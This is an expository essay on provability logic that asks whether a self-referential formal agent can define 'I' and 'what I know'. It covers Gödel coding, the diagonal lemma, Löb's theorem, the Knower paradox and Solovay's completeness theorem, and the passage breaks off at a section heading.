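# Can a self-referential agent define its own first-person notions in provability logic?

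## The question and the logic needed to state it

Provability logic studies what a formal theory of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. It goes back to 1931, when Kurt Gödel showed that numbers can stand for sentences and proofs, so that a theory about numbers is also indirectly about itself. If we treat such a theory as an idealised reasoner, or agent, and its theorems as the agent's beliefs, provability logic describes what the agent can believe about its own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recommends the subject to philosophers partly because it provides tools for studying self-reference and because provability in a fixed theory, unlike knowledge or necessity, has a single unproblematic meaning.

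A self-referential agent can hold a complete description of itself. Its axioms and rules are available to it as numbers, and it can reason about them as it does about any other numbers. But a person uses the word "I" in a way that does not seem to depend on any such description. Can the agent define, in the language in which it reasons, what "I" means, or what "what I know" means? Logicians have mostly worked on "what I know", because it has a candidate definition: the agent knows a sentence when it proves the sentence and the sentence is true. It is not obvious that a definition of "what I know" would also define "I".

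Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, defines "first-person" and "third-person" with a thought experiment. A machine reads a traveller's body, destroys it, and rebuilds it in another city after a delay of one year. Marchal takes it as a working hypothesis that a person can survive this without noticing any change. The traveller carries a diary, which the machine destroys and rebuilds with him, while an observer keeps a separate one. The observer records the year's delay, but the traveller can't know to record it without some clue from outside. Marchal calls what the observer writes the third-person view and what the traveller writes the first-person view.

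An agent made of arithmetic describes itself in the third person when it refers to itself through the number that encodes it, as an observer might. Marchal compares this to a patient discussing his own body with a surgeon. A first-person notion is one the agent would express with "I", referring to itself as itself and not as the thing that fits a certain description. Philosophers call such thoughts *de se*.

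### The agent as a theory

A formal theory has axioms and rules of inference, which a mechanical procedure must be able to check so that it can decide whether any finite sequence of sentences is a proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard example. Its language has a name for zero and symbols for successor (the next number), addition and multiplication. PA has seven axioms for these, plus induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n has it, then every number has it. Each formula with a free variable has its own induction axiom, so there are infinitely many, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

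The agent is a theory of this sort, either PA or a theory that contains it, and it believes exactly what it proves. This is a heavy idealisation, since the agent believes every consequence of its axioms, however long the proof, and its beliefs do not come in degrees. Marchal reaches much the same picture starting from machines. He stipulates that a machine believes p if and only if it asserts p, and considers only machines that believe all classical tautologies, believe q whenever they believe both p and p → q, and believe enough elementary arithmetic, including some induction.

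An agent is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only truths. Soundness implies consistency, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent agent can be unsound. In Marchal's example, a machine that asserts that London is the capital of France has a false belief but can still be consistent. It is inconsistent if it also asserts the opposite. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* adds that consistency is easier to study formally, because it depends only on which strings of symbols the agent can derive. Judging soundness requires comparing the theorems with the numbers they are about, which takes a notion of truth.

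### Codes and the provability formula

The textbook uses Gödel's own coding. Each symbol of the language gets a number: 1 for the symbol 0, 5 for the equals sign, and so on. The code of a string of symbols is the product of the primes in order, each raised to the number of the corresponding symbol. The sentence 0 = 0 has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the sentence from 2430. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, so applying the same method to the codes of its sentences gives the proof a single code. Other schemes would work equally well as long as coding and decoding are mechanical.

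The coding turns facts about text into facts about numbers. For example, the codes of the variables are 2¹², 2¹⁴, 2¹⁶ and so on, so "n is the code of a variable" holds exactly when n = 2^(12+2y) for some y. The language of PA has a formula for this condition, as it does for every relation between numbers that a machine can check. One such relation is "y is the code of a proof of the sentence with code x". If Proof(y, x) is the formula for it, then Bew(x), from the German *beweisbar* ("provable"), is the formula "there is a y such that Proof(y, x)". Bew(x) is true of exactly the codes of the agent's theorems.

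For a sentence p, □p abbreviates Bew applied to the code of p. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warns that this notation is a little misleading, because p looks like a part of □p when only the numeral for its code is. For example, the formula abbreviated by □(0 = 0) contains the numeral for 2430, the code of 0 = 0, written as a zero preceded by 2430 successor signs.

Bew satisfies three conditions, which logicians name after David Hilbert, Paul Bernays and Martin Löb:

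- If the agent proves p, then it proves □p. The proof of p has some code n, and to confirm that n codes a proof of p is a finite calculation, which the agent can carry out.
- The agent proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q). Anyone with a proof of p → q and a proof of p can join them and add q as a last line, and the agent can verify that this always works.
- The agent proves □p → □□p. The reason is that the agent can go through the argument for the rule "from p to □p" within its own theory, though the details take about a dozen pages.

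The rule that leads from p to □p applies only to sentences the agent has proved, so it differs from the sentence p → □p. An agent that believed p → □p for every p would believe that it can prove every truth.

Marchal sees a form of self-awareness here. When his machine believes p, it also believes that it believes p, and it believes that this is true of itself. The three conditions seem too weak to support that reading. An exercise in the textbook asks the reader to show that the formula "x is the code of a sentence" satisfies all three, and LessWrong's *provability predicate* makes the same observation about a formula that is trivially true of everything. Such formulas have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs, since they hold of 0 = 1 as well as 0 = 0. Bew is tied to the agent because it is built from the agent's own axioms and rules. The three conditions follow from that construction, and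 together with the diagonal lemma they suffice for Löb's theorem, which limits how far the agent can believe in the reliability of its own proofs.

### Sentences that refer to themselves

With Bew the agent can talk about its sentences, but a sentence needs a further construction to refer to itself. It can describe a procedure whose output is that very sentence. It cannot simply contain the numeral for its own code, because in the usual coding schemes the code of a sentence is larger than any number whose numeral occurs in it.

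Marchal has a compact example, which is easier to follow with some quotation marks added. Let subst(a, b) denote the text that results when one takes the text b and writes the text a, in quotation marks, in place of every X. For instance, subst('cat', 'X has three letters') denotes the text

'cat' has three letters.

Now consider the expression

subst('subst(X, X)', 'subst(X, X)').

To find out what it denotes, follow the instruction:

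1. Take the text in the right-hand place, which is subst(X, X).
2. Take the text in the left-hand place and put quotation marks around it, which gives 'subst(X, X)'.
3. Write this in place of both Xs. The result is subst('subst(X, X)', 'subst(X, X)').

The result is the original expression, so the expression denotes itself. It contains two copies of a shorter text and an operation that assembles the whole expression from them, rather than a copy of itself.

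Programmers use the same device. Arbital's *Diagonal lemma* calls writing programs that produce their own source code quining, and treats it as the computational equivalent of the lemma. An English version is: Write down the following text, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write down the following text, then write it again in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. Marchal's variant is a machine D that, when given any machine M, produces M applied to M, so when given D, it produces D applied to D. If D is built to perform a further operation T on what it would have produced, then D applied to D performs T on a description of D applied to D. A program can therefore print its own text, count its characters, or test it for some property. In this sense, a complete self-description is possible without an infinite series of nested descriptions.

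In arithmetic, numerals for codes replace quotation marks, and substitution becomes an operation on numbers. *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Raatikainen 2015) gives the proof. Let P(x) be any formula of the language, and let S(x, z, y) be the formula for "y is the code of the sentence obtained by putting the numeral for z into the formula with code x".

1. Form the formula B(x): there is a y such that S(x, x, y) and P(y). In words, if one puts into the formula with code x the numeral for its own code, the resulting sentence has a code with the property P.
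2. B(x) has a code of its own, b. Put the numeral for b in place of x, and let k be the resulting sentence: there is a y such that S(b, b, y) and P(y).
3. The sentence k also has a code, c. Since k came from putting the numeral for b into the formula with code b, the number c is the one and only y for which S(b, b, y) holds, and the agent can prove this.
4. The agent can therefore replace "there is a y such that S(b, b, y) and P(y)" with P(c), and it proves k ↔ P(c).

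Because c is the code of k, the agent has proved k ↔ P(code of k). By the diagonal lemma, such a k exists for every formula P(x) of the language.

Marchal illustrates the lemma with the formula for "x is odd". The lemma yields a sentence k that the agent proves equivalent to "the code of k is odd". Every code is even under the coding that gave 2430, so k is false rather than paradoxical, and the agent can refute it by calculation.

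An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* paraphrases such a sentence as "I have property *C*". The "I" comes from the paraphrase. The sentence k contains a numeral and a formula for substitution, and the agent proves that k is equivalent to a statement about a certain number. Besides, k refers to itself, not to the agent.

### Three things "definable" can mean

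In a weaker version of the diagonal lemma, k and P(code of k) are either both true or both false, but the agent need not prove that they are equivalent. The word "definable" is also ambiguous between what is true of the numbers and what the agent can prove about them, and its use in the literature varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some authors say a formula "defines" a set of numbers when the theory proves the formula for every member and refutes it for every non-member. Others require only that the theory prove the formula for every member and for nothing else. Distinguishing three meanings of "definable" helps with the question about "I" and "what I know".

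The minimum requirement is a sentence for each case. For every sentence p, the agent's language contains □p ∧ p, which is true exactly when the agent proves p and p is true. If p is "7 is odd", then □p ∧ p means "the agent proves that 7 is odd, and 7 is odd". The agent proves both halves. But this method only produces sentences one at a time, so the agent can't use it to generalise. To state "something that I know mentions the number 7", the agent would need a single formula with a variable that ranges over the codes of all sentences.

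A notion is definable from inside when a single formula covers all cases and the agent itself proves that the formula meets the defining conditions. For example, let odd(x) be "there is a y such that x = 2y + 1". The defining conditions are that 0 is not odd, and that x + 1 is odd exactly when x is not. PA proves both, the second by induction for all x at once. A formula can be useful to the agent even without such a general proof. LibreTexts' *Representable Sets and Functions* describes a formula for a function that takes 4 to 16. The theory proves the formula for the pair 4 and 16, refutes it for 4 and 17, and proves for each particular input that exactly one output fits.

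A notion is definable from outside when a single formula picks out exactly the right cases, whether or not the agent can prove that it does. An example is the formula "x is odd, and PA proves no contradiction", or odd(x) ∧ ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is some fixed contradiction. If PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, this formula is true of exactly the odd numbers, and the usual axioms of set theory prove that it is. An agent that proves exactly what PA proves can show that 3 is odd, but not that the formula is true of 3. That would require PA to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent theory of this kind.

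The example is artificial, but Bew shows a similar split. From outside, Bew is true of exactly the sentences the agent proves. The agent can confirm every positive case, since it proves □p whenever it proves p, but if it is consistent, it can confirm no negative case. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof that even one sentence is unprovable would also prove the agent's consistency, which a consistent agent cannot prove. Bew therefore counts as definable from inside if it only has to meet the conditions of Hilbert, Bernays and Löb, which the agent can establish, but not if the agent must also reach the right verdict on every sentence.

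To define "what I know", the agent would need a single formula K(x) that makes K(code of p) equivalent to □p ∧ p for every sentence p. Bew(x) already expresses the left half, because □p depends only on the code of p. The right half is p itself, but K(x) applies only to codes, so the agent would also need a formula that is true of a sentence's code exactly when the sentence is true. Alfred Tarski showed in the early 1930s that arithmetic contains no such formula.

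## How provability, truth and knowledge came apart, 1931 to 1963

Of provability, truth and knowledge, only provability turned out to be definable by a formula of the agent's language. The diagonal lemma holds for every formula of that language, so anyone who proposes a formula for truth or knowledge must also accept the sentence that the lemma builds from its negation. Gödel built such a sentence from "not provable" in 1931, and Tarski built one from "not true" soon afterwards. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the sentence built from "provable", and in 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox about the one built from "not known".

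### "Not provable"

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows from applying the lemma to the formula ¬Bew(x). This gives a sentence g for which the agent proves g ↔ ¬□g. Suppose the agent proves g. It can confirm that proof, so it also proves □g. But it also proves ¬□g, which is equivalent to g, so it is inconsistent. A consistent agent therefore does not prove g. From outside the system, we can see that g is then true, because g holds exactly when the agent has no proof of it. A sound agent can't prove ¬g either, since ¬g is false.

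The argument uses no advanced mathematics. As *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, explains, the second incompleteness theorem comes from carrying out the same argument inside the theory, and PA is strong enough for that. Let ¬□⊥ be the statement that the agent is consistent. The agent proves each of these lines:

1. g → ¬□g. This is half of the equivalence above.
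2. □g → □¬□g. Since the agent proves line 1, it also proves □(g → ¬□g), and □ distributes over the arrow.
3. □g → □□g. This is one of the conditions of Hilbert, Bernays and Löb.
4. □g → □⊥. By lines 2 and 3, a proof of g would bring with it proofs of both □g and ¬□g.
5. ¬□⊥ → ¬□g. This is line 4 turned round.

If the agent proved ¬□⊥, then by line 5 it would also prove ¬□g, and therefore g. No consistent agent of this kind proves g, so none can prove its own consistency.

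The agent also proves the converse of line 5, because if it proved a contradiction, it could prove everything, including g. So the agent proves g ↔ ¬□⊥. The sentence g, which seemed to be about itself, is equivalent to a statement of the agent's consistency that contains no self-reference.

An agent's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, since an inconsistent agent proves every statement, including that one. A consistent agent can also prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. Take PA and add the axiom "PA proves a contradiction". If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged theory is consistent as well. Yet the enlarged theory proves its own inconsistency, because it proves everything PA proves. Adding the opposite axiom, "PA proves no contradiction", gives an agent that can prove PA's consistency but not its own. This step can be repeated indefinitely,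 but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to each new agent.

In a 1951 lecture, which the chapter quotes, Gödel concluded that nobody can consistently claim to see with mathematical certainty that certain axioms are all correct and also believe that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, but their consistency does not follow from the axioms.

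### "Not true"

Suppose that for some formula True(x) the agent proved True(p) ↔ p for every sentence p, where True(p) is short for True applied to the code of p. Applying the lemma to ¬True(x) gives a sentence t for which the agent proves t ↔ ¬True(t). The agent would also prove True(t) ↔ t, so it would prove t ↔ ¬t, a contradiction.

The sentence t is a formal version of the Liar, "this sentence is not true". Suppose that True(x) holds of the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic and of no others. The equivalence t ↔ ¬True(t) is a truth of elementary arithmetic, so t is true exactly when True(x) fails to hold of its code, which means exactly when t is not true. This is a contradiction, so no formula in the language of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. The argument doesn't depend on how much the agent can prove, so a stronger theory can't supply one. The language of set theory has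 a formula for arithmetical truth, but none for the truth of its own sentences.

Tarski's theorem gives another proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The formula Bew(x) defines the set of sentences the agent proves, but no formula in the same language defines the set of true sentences, so the two sets differ. If the agent is sound, it proves only true sentences, so there must be true sentences it does not prove.

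*Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander 2003), a doctoral thesis on reasoning systems that can examine their own beliefs, restates Tarski's theorem with knowledge in place of truth. The condition True(p) ↔ p then splits into "everything known is true" and "everything true is known", so the theorem rules out an agent whose knowledge is both correct and complete. Bolander remarks that researchers in artificial intelligence never expected to build such an agent. They were worried by other results, which rely on far weaker assumptions.

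### "Provable"

Henkin's sentence is the counterpart of Gödel's without the negation. Applying the lemma to Bew(x) yields a sentence h for which the agent proves h ↔ □h. If the agent proves h, then h is true, and if it doesn't, then h is false. Neither case leads to a contradiction, so the argument about g doesn't settle whether the agent proves h.

Löb settled the matter in 1955 by proving that, for any sentence p, if the agent proves □p → p, then it proves p. Since the agent proves □h → h, it proves h.

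Löb's proof resembles a joke proof that Santa Claus exists, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses as an introduction. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists, and we supposed that S is true, so he exists. So we have shown that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. This is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Logicians call this Curry's paradox. Löb turned the paradox into a theorem by replacing "true", which arithmetic cannot define, with "provable", which it can.

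Assume that the agent proves □p → p. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula Bew(x) → p. This gives a sentence k for which the agent proves k ↔ (□k → p). The agent then proves each of these lines:

1. k → (□k → p). This is half of the equivalence.
2. □(k → (□k → p)). The agent has proved line 1, so it can prove that it has.
3. □k → □(□k → p). This distributes □ over the first arrow of line 2.
4. □k → (□□k → □p). This distributes □ once more.
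5. □k → □□k. This is again one of the conditions on Bew.
6. □k → □p. This follows from lines 4 and 5.
7. □k → p. This follows from line 6 and the assumption □p → p.
8. k. Line 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence for k.
9. □k. The agent has proved line 8, so it can prove that it has.
10. p. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The assumption □p → p enters only at line 7. Everything before that holds for any p at all.

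The second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Since ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, an agent that proves ¬□⊥ also proves ⊥. The version of Tarski's theorem about what the agent can prove also follows. If the agent proved True(p) ↔ p for every p, the formula True would satisfy all the conditions that the proof of Löb's theorem places on Bew. The agent would also prove True(p) → p for every p, so it would prove every p.

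Löb's theorem also sets an exact limit on the agent's trust in itself. A consistent agent proves □p → p ("if I can prove p, then p") only when it already proves p, and the conditional is then trivial, because a proved sentence follows from anything. If the agent is sound, □p → p is true for every p, since the agent never proves a falsehood. But when it can't prove a conjecture, it also can't prove that the conjecture would be true if it had a proof.

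Löb also showed that the agent can prove a version of this result about itself, namely □(□p → p) → □p. Call this sentence s. By the theorem just proved, the agent only needs to prove □s → s. To do so, it assumes □s and □(□p → p) and derives □p. From □(□p → p) it gets □□(□p → p), and with □s it then gets □□p. Distributing □ over the implication in □(□p → p) gives □□p → □p, and so □p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that the principle first appeared as an axiom about an abstract □ in 1963, in a paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, unrelated to arithmetic.

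### "Not known"

The paradox about knowledge began as a puzzle about a school examination. A teacher announces an examination for the coming week and says the pupils will not know beforehand which day it will be. The pupils then seem able to argue that no such examination is possible. According to the philosopher Patrick Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* (1988), Kaplan and Montague refined this puzzle into the one they called the Knower.

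Let Know(x) be a predicate of codes, and let Know(p) be short for Know applied to the code of p. The diagonal lemma applies whether Know is a formula of arithmetic or a new symbol added to the agent's language with axioms about it. A contradiction follows if the agent proves Know(p) → p for every p (factivity) and proves Know(p) whenever it proves p (the rule "if proved, then known").

1. n ↔ ¬Know(n). The diagonal lemma supplies such an n.
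2. Know(n) → n. This is factivity.
3. Know(n) → ¬Know(n). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬Know(n). A sentence that implies its own negation is false.
5. n. This follows from lines 1 and 4.
6. Know(n). The agent has proved n, so by the rule it knows n.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. If Bew replaced Know, the sentence n would be Gödel's g, and the derivation would stop at line 2, because a consistent agent does not prove □g → g.

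Bolander uses the example of a Mr X and the sentence "Mr X does not know this sentence". If Mr X knew the sentence, it would be false, and nobody can know something false. So Mr X does not know it, and it is therefore true. Another person, Mr Y, can follow this argument and come to know the sentence without contradiction. A contradiction arises only when Mr X follows the argument himself, because he then comes to know a sentence that is true only if he does not know it.

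It is tempting to object that the rule is too generous. Line 5 depends on factivity as well as on arithmetic, and perhaps what follows from factivity need not count as known. Montague's theorem of 1963 meets this objection by spelling out what the agent has to know. In Bolander's slightly simplified version there are four assumptions:

- Factivity: Know(p) → p.
- Known factivity: Know(Know(p) → p).
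- Known arithmetic: Know(p), for every p that elementary arithmetic proves.
- Closure: if the agent knows p and knows p → q, then it knows q.

The sentence n is the same as before.

1. Know(n → ¬Know(n)). Known arithmetic, since the lemma is a theorem of elementary arithmetic.
2. Know(Know(n) → n). Known factivity.
3. Know(¬Know(n)). Closure. The sentences known at lines 1 and 2 imply ¬Know(n) by logic alone, and the agent knows the logic.
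4. Know(¬Know(n) → n). Known arithmetic again.
5. Know(n). Closure, from lines 3 and 4.
6. ¬Know(n). Factivity and the lemma, exactly as in the shorter derivation.

Each assumption looks harmless for an idealised agent. The agent only has to know some elementary arithmetic, know that whatever it knows is true, and draw conclusions from what it knows.

In 1980 Richmond Thomason extended the result to belief, for which factivity fails. Lines 1 to 5 assume only that the agent accepts factivity. So an agent that believes its own beliefs are true comes to believe n and also that it does not believe n. If it notices that it believes n, it also believes that it believes n. It then believes a sentence and its negation, which Thomason's last assumption forbids. Provability avoids this contradiction because the agent would have to prove "if I prove n, then n" without having proved n, and Löb's theorem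 rules that out for any consistent agent.

*Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes Kaplan and Montague's results as generalising Tarski's theorem, and comparing the assumptions supports this. Tarski needed both True(p) → p and its converse, p → True(p), for every sentence. The Knower paradox keeps the first assumption, with knowledge in place of truth, but replaces the converse, "whatever is true is known", with the much weaker "whatever is proved is known".

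Sentences that nobody contrived can cause the trouble too. Bolander gives an example in which nobody intends any self-reference. A robot that stacks blocks wants to record that it knows nothing about a striped block. It stores the sentence "I know no sentence that is about a striped block", and a sentence counts as being about a striped block if it contains the word "striped". The stored sentence contains that word, so it applies to itself. If the robot knows the sentence, then by factivity the sentence is true, and so the robot does not know it. The robot's designer would have had no warning of this problem, which Bolander repairs with a better definition of "about".

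### Factivity, the rule and Löb's principle

The Knower needs a predicate, because the diagonal lemma needs one. A related conflict arises for any notion N that attaches to sentences, whether or not a formula defines it. Suppose that N satisfies factivity, Np → p, that it obeys the rule from p to Np, and that it satisfies Löb's principle, N(Np → p) → Np. Now let p be ⊥:

1. N⊥ → ⊥, by factivity.
2. N(N⊥ → ⊥), by the rule applied to line 1.
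3. N⊥, by Löb's principle applied to line 2.
4. ⊥, from lines 1 and 3.

In reasoning about provability, the agent keeps the rule and Löb's principle but gives up factivity, □p → p. The logic of this reasoning is GL, which cannot contain factivity because of the case where p is ⊥, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

GLS is the logic of what is true about a sound agent's provability, rather than of what the agent can prove about it. In GLS, □p → p holds for every p, since the agent proves only truths, and Löb's principle holds as well. The rule of necessitation, which infers □p from p, fails because □⊥ → ⊥ is true but, by the second incompleteness theorem, the agent cannot prove it.

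Truth and knowledge both satisfy factivity and the necessitation rule, so they cannot satisfy Löb's principle. "If p is known, then p" is itself known for every p, so the principle would make every sentence known, including "0 = 1". The knower Kp, defined as □p ∧ p, satisfies both factivity and the rule. The agent proves (□p ∧ p) → p by logic alone, and whenever it proves p, it also proves □p and therefore □p ∧ p. No contradiction follows, and the resulting logic, S4Grz, is a logic of knowledge.

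Löb's proof works for any formula that satisfies the conditions of Hilbert, Bernays and Löb, so no formula in the agent's language can define a notion that satisfies those conditions but not Löb's principle. Truth and knowledge are two such notions, and Marchal later built on this limit to what the agent can define.

### Ways out of the Knower

Montague concluded that necessity is not a predicate of sentences, and many logicians applied his conclusion to knowledge. A predicate such as Bew(x) applies to a sentence's name or code number, whereas an operator such as "not" attaches to the sentence itself to form a longer one. An ordinary operator has no place for a variable over codes, so the diagonal lemma does not apply to it and nobody can construct n. If necessity is treated as a predicate, Montague wrote, "virtually all of modal logic, even the weak system S1, must be sacrificed."

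The expression □p ∧ p is an operator in this sense, so an agent that relies on it cannot generalise about what it knows. Bolander lists statements that an agent with only an operator cannot express, including "some of my beliefs are false" and "I have no contradictory beliefs". He wants agents that can examine themselves, so he keeps the predicate and looks for other remedies.

Treating knowledge as an operator rather than a predicate also does not always avoid the contradiction. Grim's *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* (1993) builds a theory that assigns every formula a complete sentence as its code, allows quantification over sentences, and includes an operator that expresses the diagonal construction. The theory is consistent if elementary arithmetic is, and Grim proves a diagonal lemma for operators in it. Adding an operator for "the formula that this sentence stands for is known"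 then leads to the same contradiction as the predicate, even though it attaches to sentences as an operator should. A plain knowledge operator, which applies to p directly, can be added to the same theory without contradiction.

Other logicians had already shown the reverse. Brian Skyrms, Tyler Burge and C. Anthony Anderson arranged knowledge or necessity predicates in levels, and Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque restricted a predicate to what an operator could have expressed. These predicates escape the paradox. Grim concedes that a critic might call his operators disguised predicates, and theirs disguised operators, but a critic who does so has given up the definition by grammatical form. I think his diagnosis is the right one: what matters is whether the notion can reach sentences about its own application. -

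A second way out keeps the predicate but gives up the rule that the agent knows whatever it proves, so the agent can prove n without knowing n. This is consistent, as we can see by adding factivity for Know to PA and reading Know(p) as "PA proves p". Every new axiom is then true if PA is sound, and n becomes Gödel's sentence for PA. The enlarged agent proves n but PA does not, so ¬Know(n) is true, as in line 4. But Know now describes what a weaker agent could prove, and it leaves out the knowledge the stronger agent gained by accepting factivity.

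One might defend the rule's failure for human beings by pointing to their limited powers, but an idealised agent has no such limits. A commenter on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (December 2025) suggested that n, written out in full, is too long and complicated for a person to believe. He granted that a cleverer being could believe it, and Schwarz replied that the paradox then returns for that being.

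Schwarz regards the concept of knowledge as inconsistent, and uses this against the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that a human mind can do more than any machine. Lucas argued that if my mathematical beliefs were the output of a machine, there would be a Gödel sentence that the machine could not prove but that I could see to be true. Schwarz objects that this assumes we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge, which the Knower paradox suggests we can't. The paradox uses only factivity and the assumption that one can come to know a sentence by deducing it from known premises, and Lucas relies on something close to the second. Schwarz holds that such assumptions belong to the concept of knowledge, much as True(p) ↔ p belongs to the concept of truth. He thinks the concept works well enough in ordinary life, but that no serious philosophical argument can rest on it.

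On 20 April 2026 the commenter objected that the paradox comes very close to merely repeating the Liar. Knowledge is truth plus some further condition, so he replaced that condition with an irrelevant fact, defining K*(p) as "p is true, and the sky is blue". K* is also factive, so the lemma and the argument of lines 1 to 5 yield a sentence m that is provable and for which K*(m) is false. If m holds, then m is true, so the other half of K*(m) must be false, and the sky is not blue. Nobody would conclude from this that the concept of blueness is inconsistent, because the fault lies with truth. The commenter said "very close" because, as he acknowledged, the step from m to "m is true" can be challenged.

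Schwarz answered the same day and largely agreed. He wrote that because knowledge entails truth, it is not too surprising that a knowledge predicate of sentences leads to paradox, and that he is interested in belief partly because he wants paradoxes that do not depend on the Liar. The commenter then offered one about possibility, using a sentence q equivalent to "q is not consistent with what I know". If "consistent with what I know" means that I don't know the negation, then the negation of q is equivalent to "I do not know the negation of q", which is the Knower's sentence. The premise that every truth is consistent with what I know is then factivity in another form, so the paradox relies on factivity even though it seems to avoid it.

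The objection weakens the case that knowledge is inconsistent in its own right, so more depends on the argument from belief. In that argument, Schwarz considers the sentences that follow in PA from what a person believes. If a machine could list the beliefs, and they are consistent with PA, then these consequences form a theory to which Löb's theorem applies. The theory cannot contain the arithmetical statement that 0 = 1 does not follow from the person's beliefs. *The Unprovability of Consistency* has a similar example with 1 + 1 = 3. Schwarz finds such results highly counterintuitive, but no contradiction follows from them. The theory is an agent of the kind described earlier, and Schwarz has derived the second incompleteness theorem for it. To show that the concept of belief is inconsistent, one would have to add the assumption that believing includes believing in one's own consistency.

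Schwarz took the result to mean that he could not consistently believe his mathematical beliefs to be consistent. The commenter found a gap in that step on 17 April, and Schwarz conceded it two days later. Someone whose only mathematical belief is 0 = 0 can also believe "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" without believing any arithmetical sentence about codes. To get from that belief to the arithmetical sentence, they would have to recognise the sentences the formula describes as their own beliefs. *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that Lucas's argument has the same gap, since I would need not only to believe that "my mathematical beliefs" are consistent but also to be aware of exactly which sentences those beliefs are.

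## Provability logic and the definition of the knower, 1976 to 1980

By the early 1970s logicians knew several laws of provability that PA can prove, such as □p → □□p and Löb's principle, but they did not know whether there were others. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL contains all such laws. He also proved that GLS contains every law true of a sound agent's provability, including those the agent cannot prove. By 1980 other logicians had found the laws of the knower, Kp.

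### GL and what the agent can prove

The formulas of GL contain letters that stand for sentences (p, q and so on), the contradiction ⊥, the connectives of ordinary logic, and □. The axioms are:

- every tautology of ordinary propositional logic;
- □(p → q) → (□p → □q);
- □(□p → p) → □p, which is Löb's principle.

Any formula may replace a letter. Modus ponens leads from p and p → q to q, and necessitation leads from p to □p.

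The principle □p → □□p is not on the list because it follows from the rest. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, used the proof-checking program Lean to verify Solovay's theorem for GL and much else. They call the derivation of □p → □□p "a tedious puzzle" and simply add the principle as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines a short derivation, which applies Löb's principle to the sentence □p ∧ p:

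1. p → (□(□p ∧ p) → (□p ∧ p)). Suppose p and □(□p ∧ p). If the agent can prove □p ∧ p, it can prove p, so □p holds as well as p.
2. □p → □(□(□p ∧ p) → (□p ∧ p)). This applies necessitation to line 1 and distributes the box.
3. □(□(□p ∧ p) → (□p ∧ p)) → □(□p ∧ p). This is Löb's principle with □p ∧ p in place of p.
4. □p → □(□p ∧ p). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □p → □□p. Whoever can prove □p ∧ p can prove □p.

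Assigning an arithmetical sentence to each letter and reading □ as Bew turns every modal formula into a sentence of arithmetic. Solovay's theorem is that a modal formula belongs to GL if and only if PA proves the resulting sentence for every assignment.

Logicians already knew that PA proves every arithmetical translation of a theorem of GL, because Bew satisfies the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions and PA can prove Löb's theorem about itself. To prove the converse, Solovay had to take any formula A that is not a theorem of GL and find arithmetical sentences to substitute for its letters so that PA does not prove the result.

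He started with finite trees in which each letter is true or false at each point, and □A is true at a point if A is true at every point above it. Krister Segerberg had shown in 1971 that GL contains exactly the formulas true at every point of every such tree. At a topmost point, □A is true whatever A is, since no point lies above it. If p is false there, then □p → p is false too, so GL does not contain that formula.

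Suppose that A is false at the root of some tree. Solovay's construction has these steps:

1. Add an extra point, 0, below the root. Define a procedure that starts at 0 and goes through the numbers in order. When it reaches a number that codes a proof in PA of "the procedure does not come to rest at j", and j is above its present position, it moves to j. The definition refers to the procedure's own final position, and the diagonal lemma makes this possible.
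2. For each letter p, choose the sentence "the procedure comes to rest at a point where p is true". PA can then prove that if the procedure comes to rest at the root, the sentence obtained from A is false.
3. In fact the procedure never leaves 0. The tree is finite, so if it left, it would come to rest at some point j after finding a proof that it does not. PA would then have proved a falsehood.
4. If PA proved the sentence obtained from A, it would also prove that the procedure does not come to rest at the root. On reaching that proof, the procedure would move to the root, which step 3 rules out. So PA does not prove the sentence.

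*Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) states a stronger form of the theorem, in which a single choice of sentences works for every formula outside GL. *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) proves the theorem without the self-referential construction.

The trees also make GL decidable. For any formula, a machine can determine whether it belongs to GL, although no machine can determine for every sentence of arithmetic whether PA proves it.

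Solovay's theorem holds for many agents besides PA. *On the Theory of Self-Reference* (Rautenberg, 2010) gives the exact condition for sufficiently strong theories. Suppose we add to an agent the statement that it is consistent, then the statement that the enlarged agent is consistent, and so on. The original agent's logic is GL if and only if this never produces a contradiction. Every sound agent meets this condition, so the laws of provability do not distinguish one sound agent from another. PA with the added axiom "PA proves a contradiction" fails at the first step because it proves its own inconsistency. Its logic is GL with □⊥ as an extra axiom.

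### GLS and what is true of the agent

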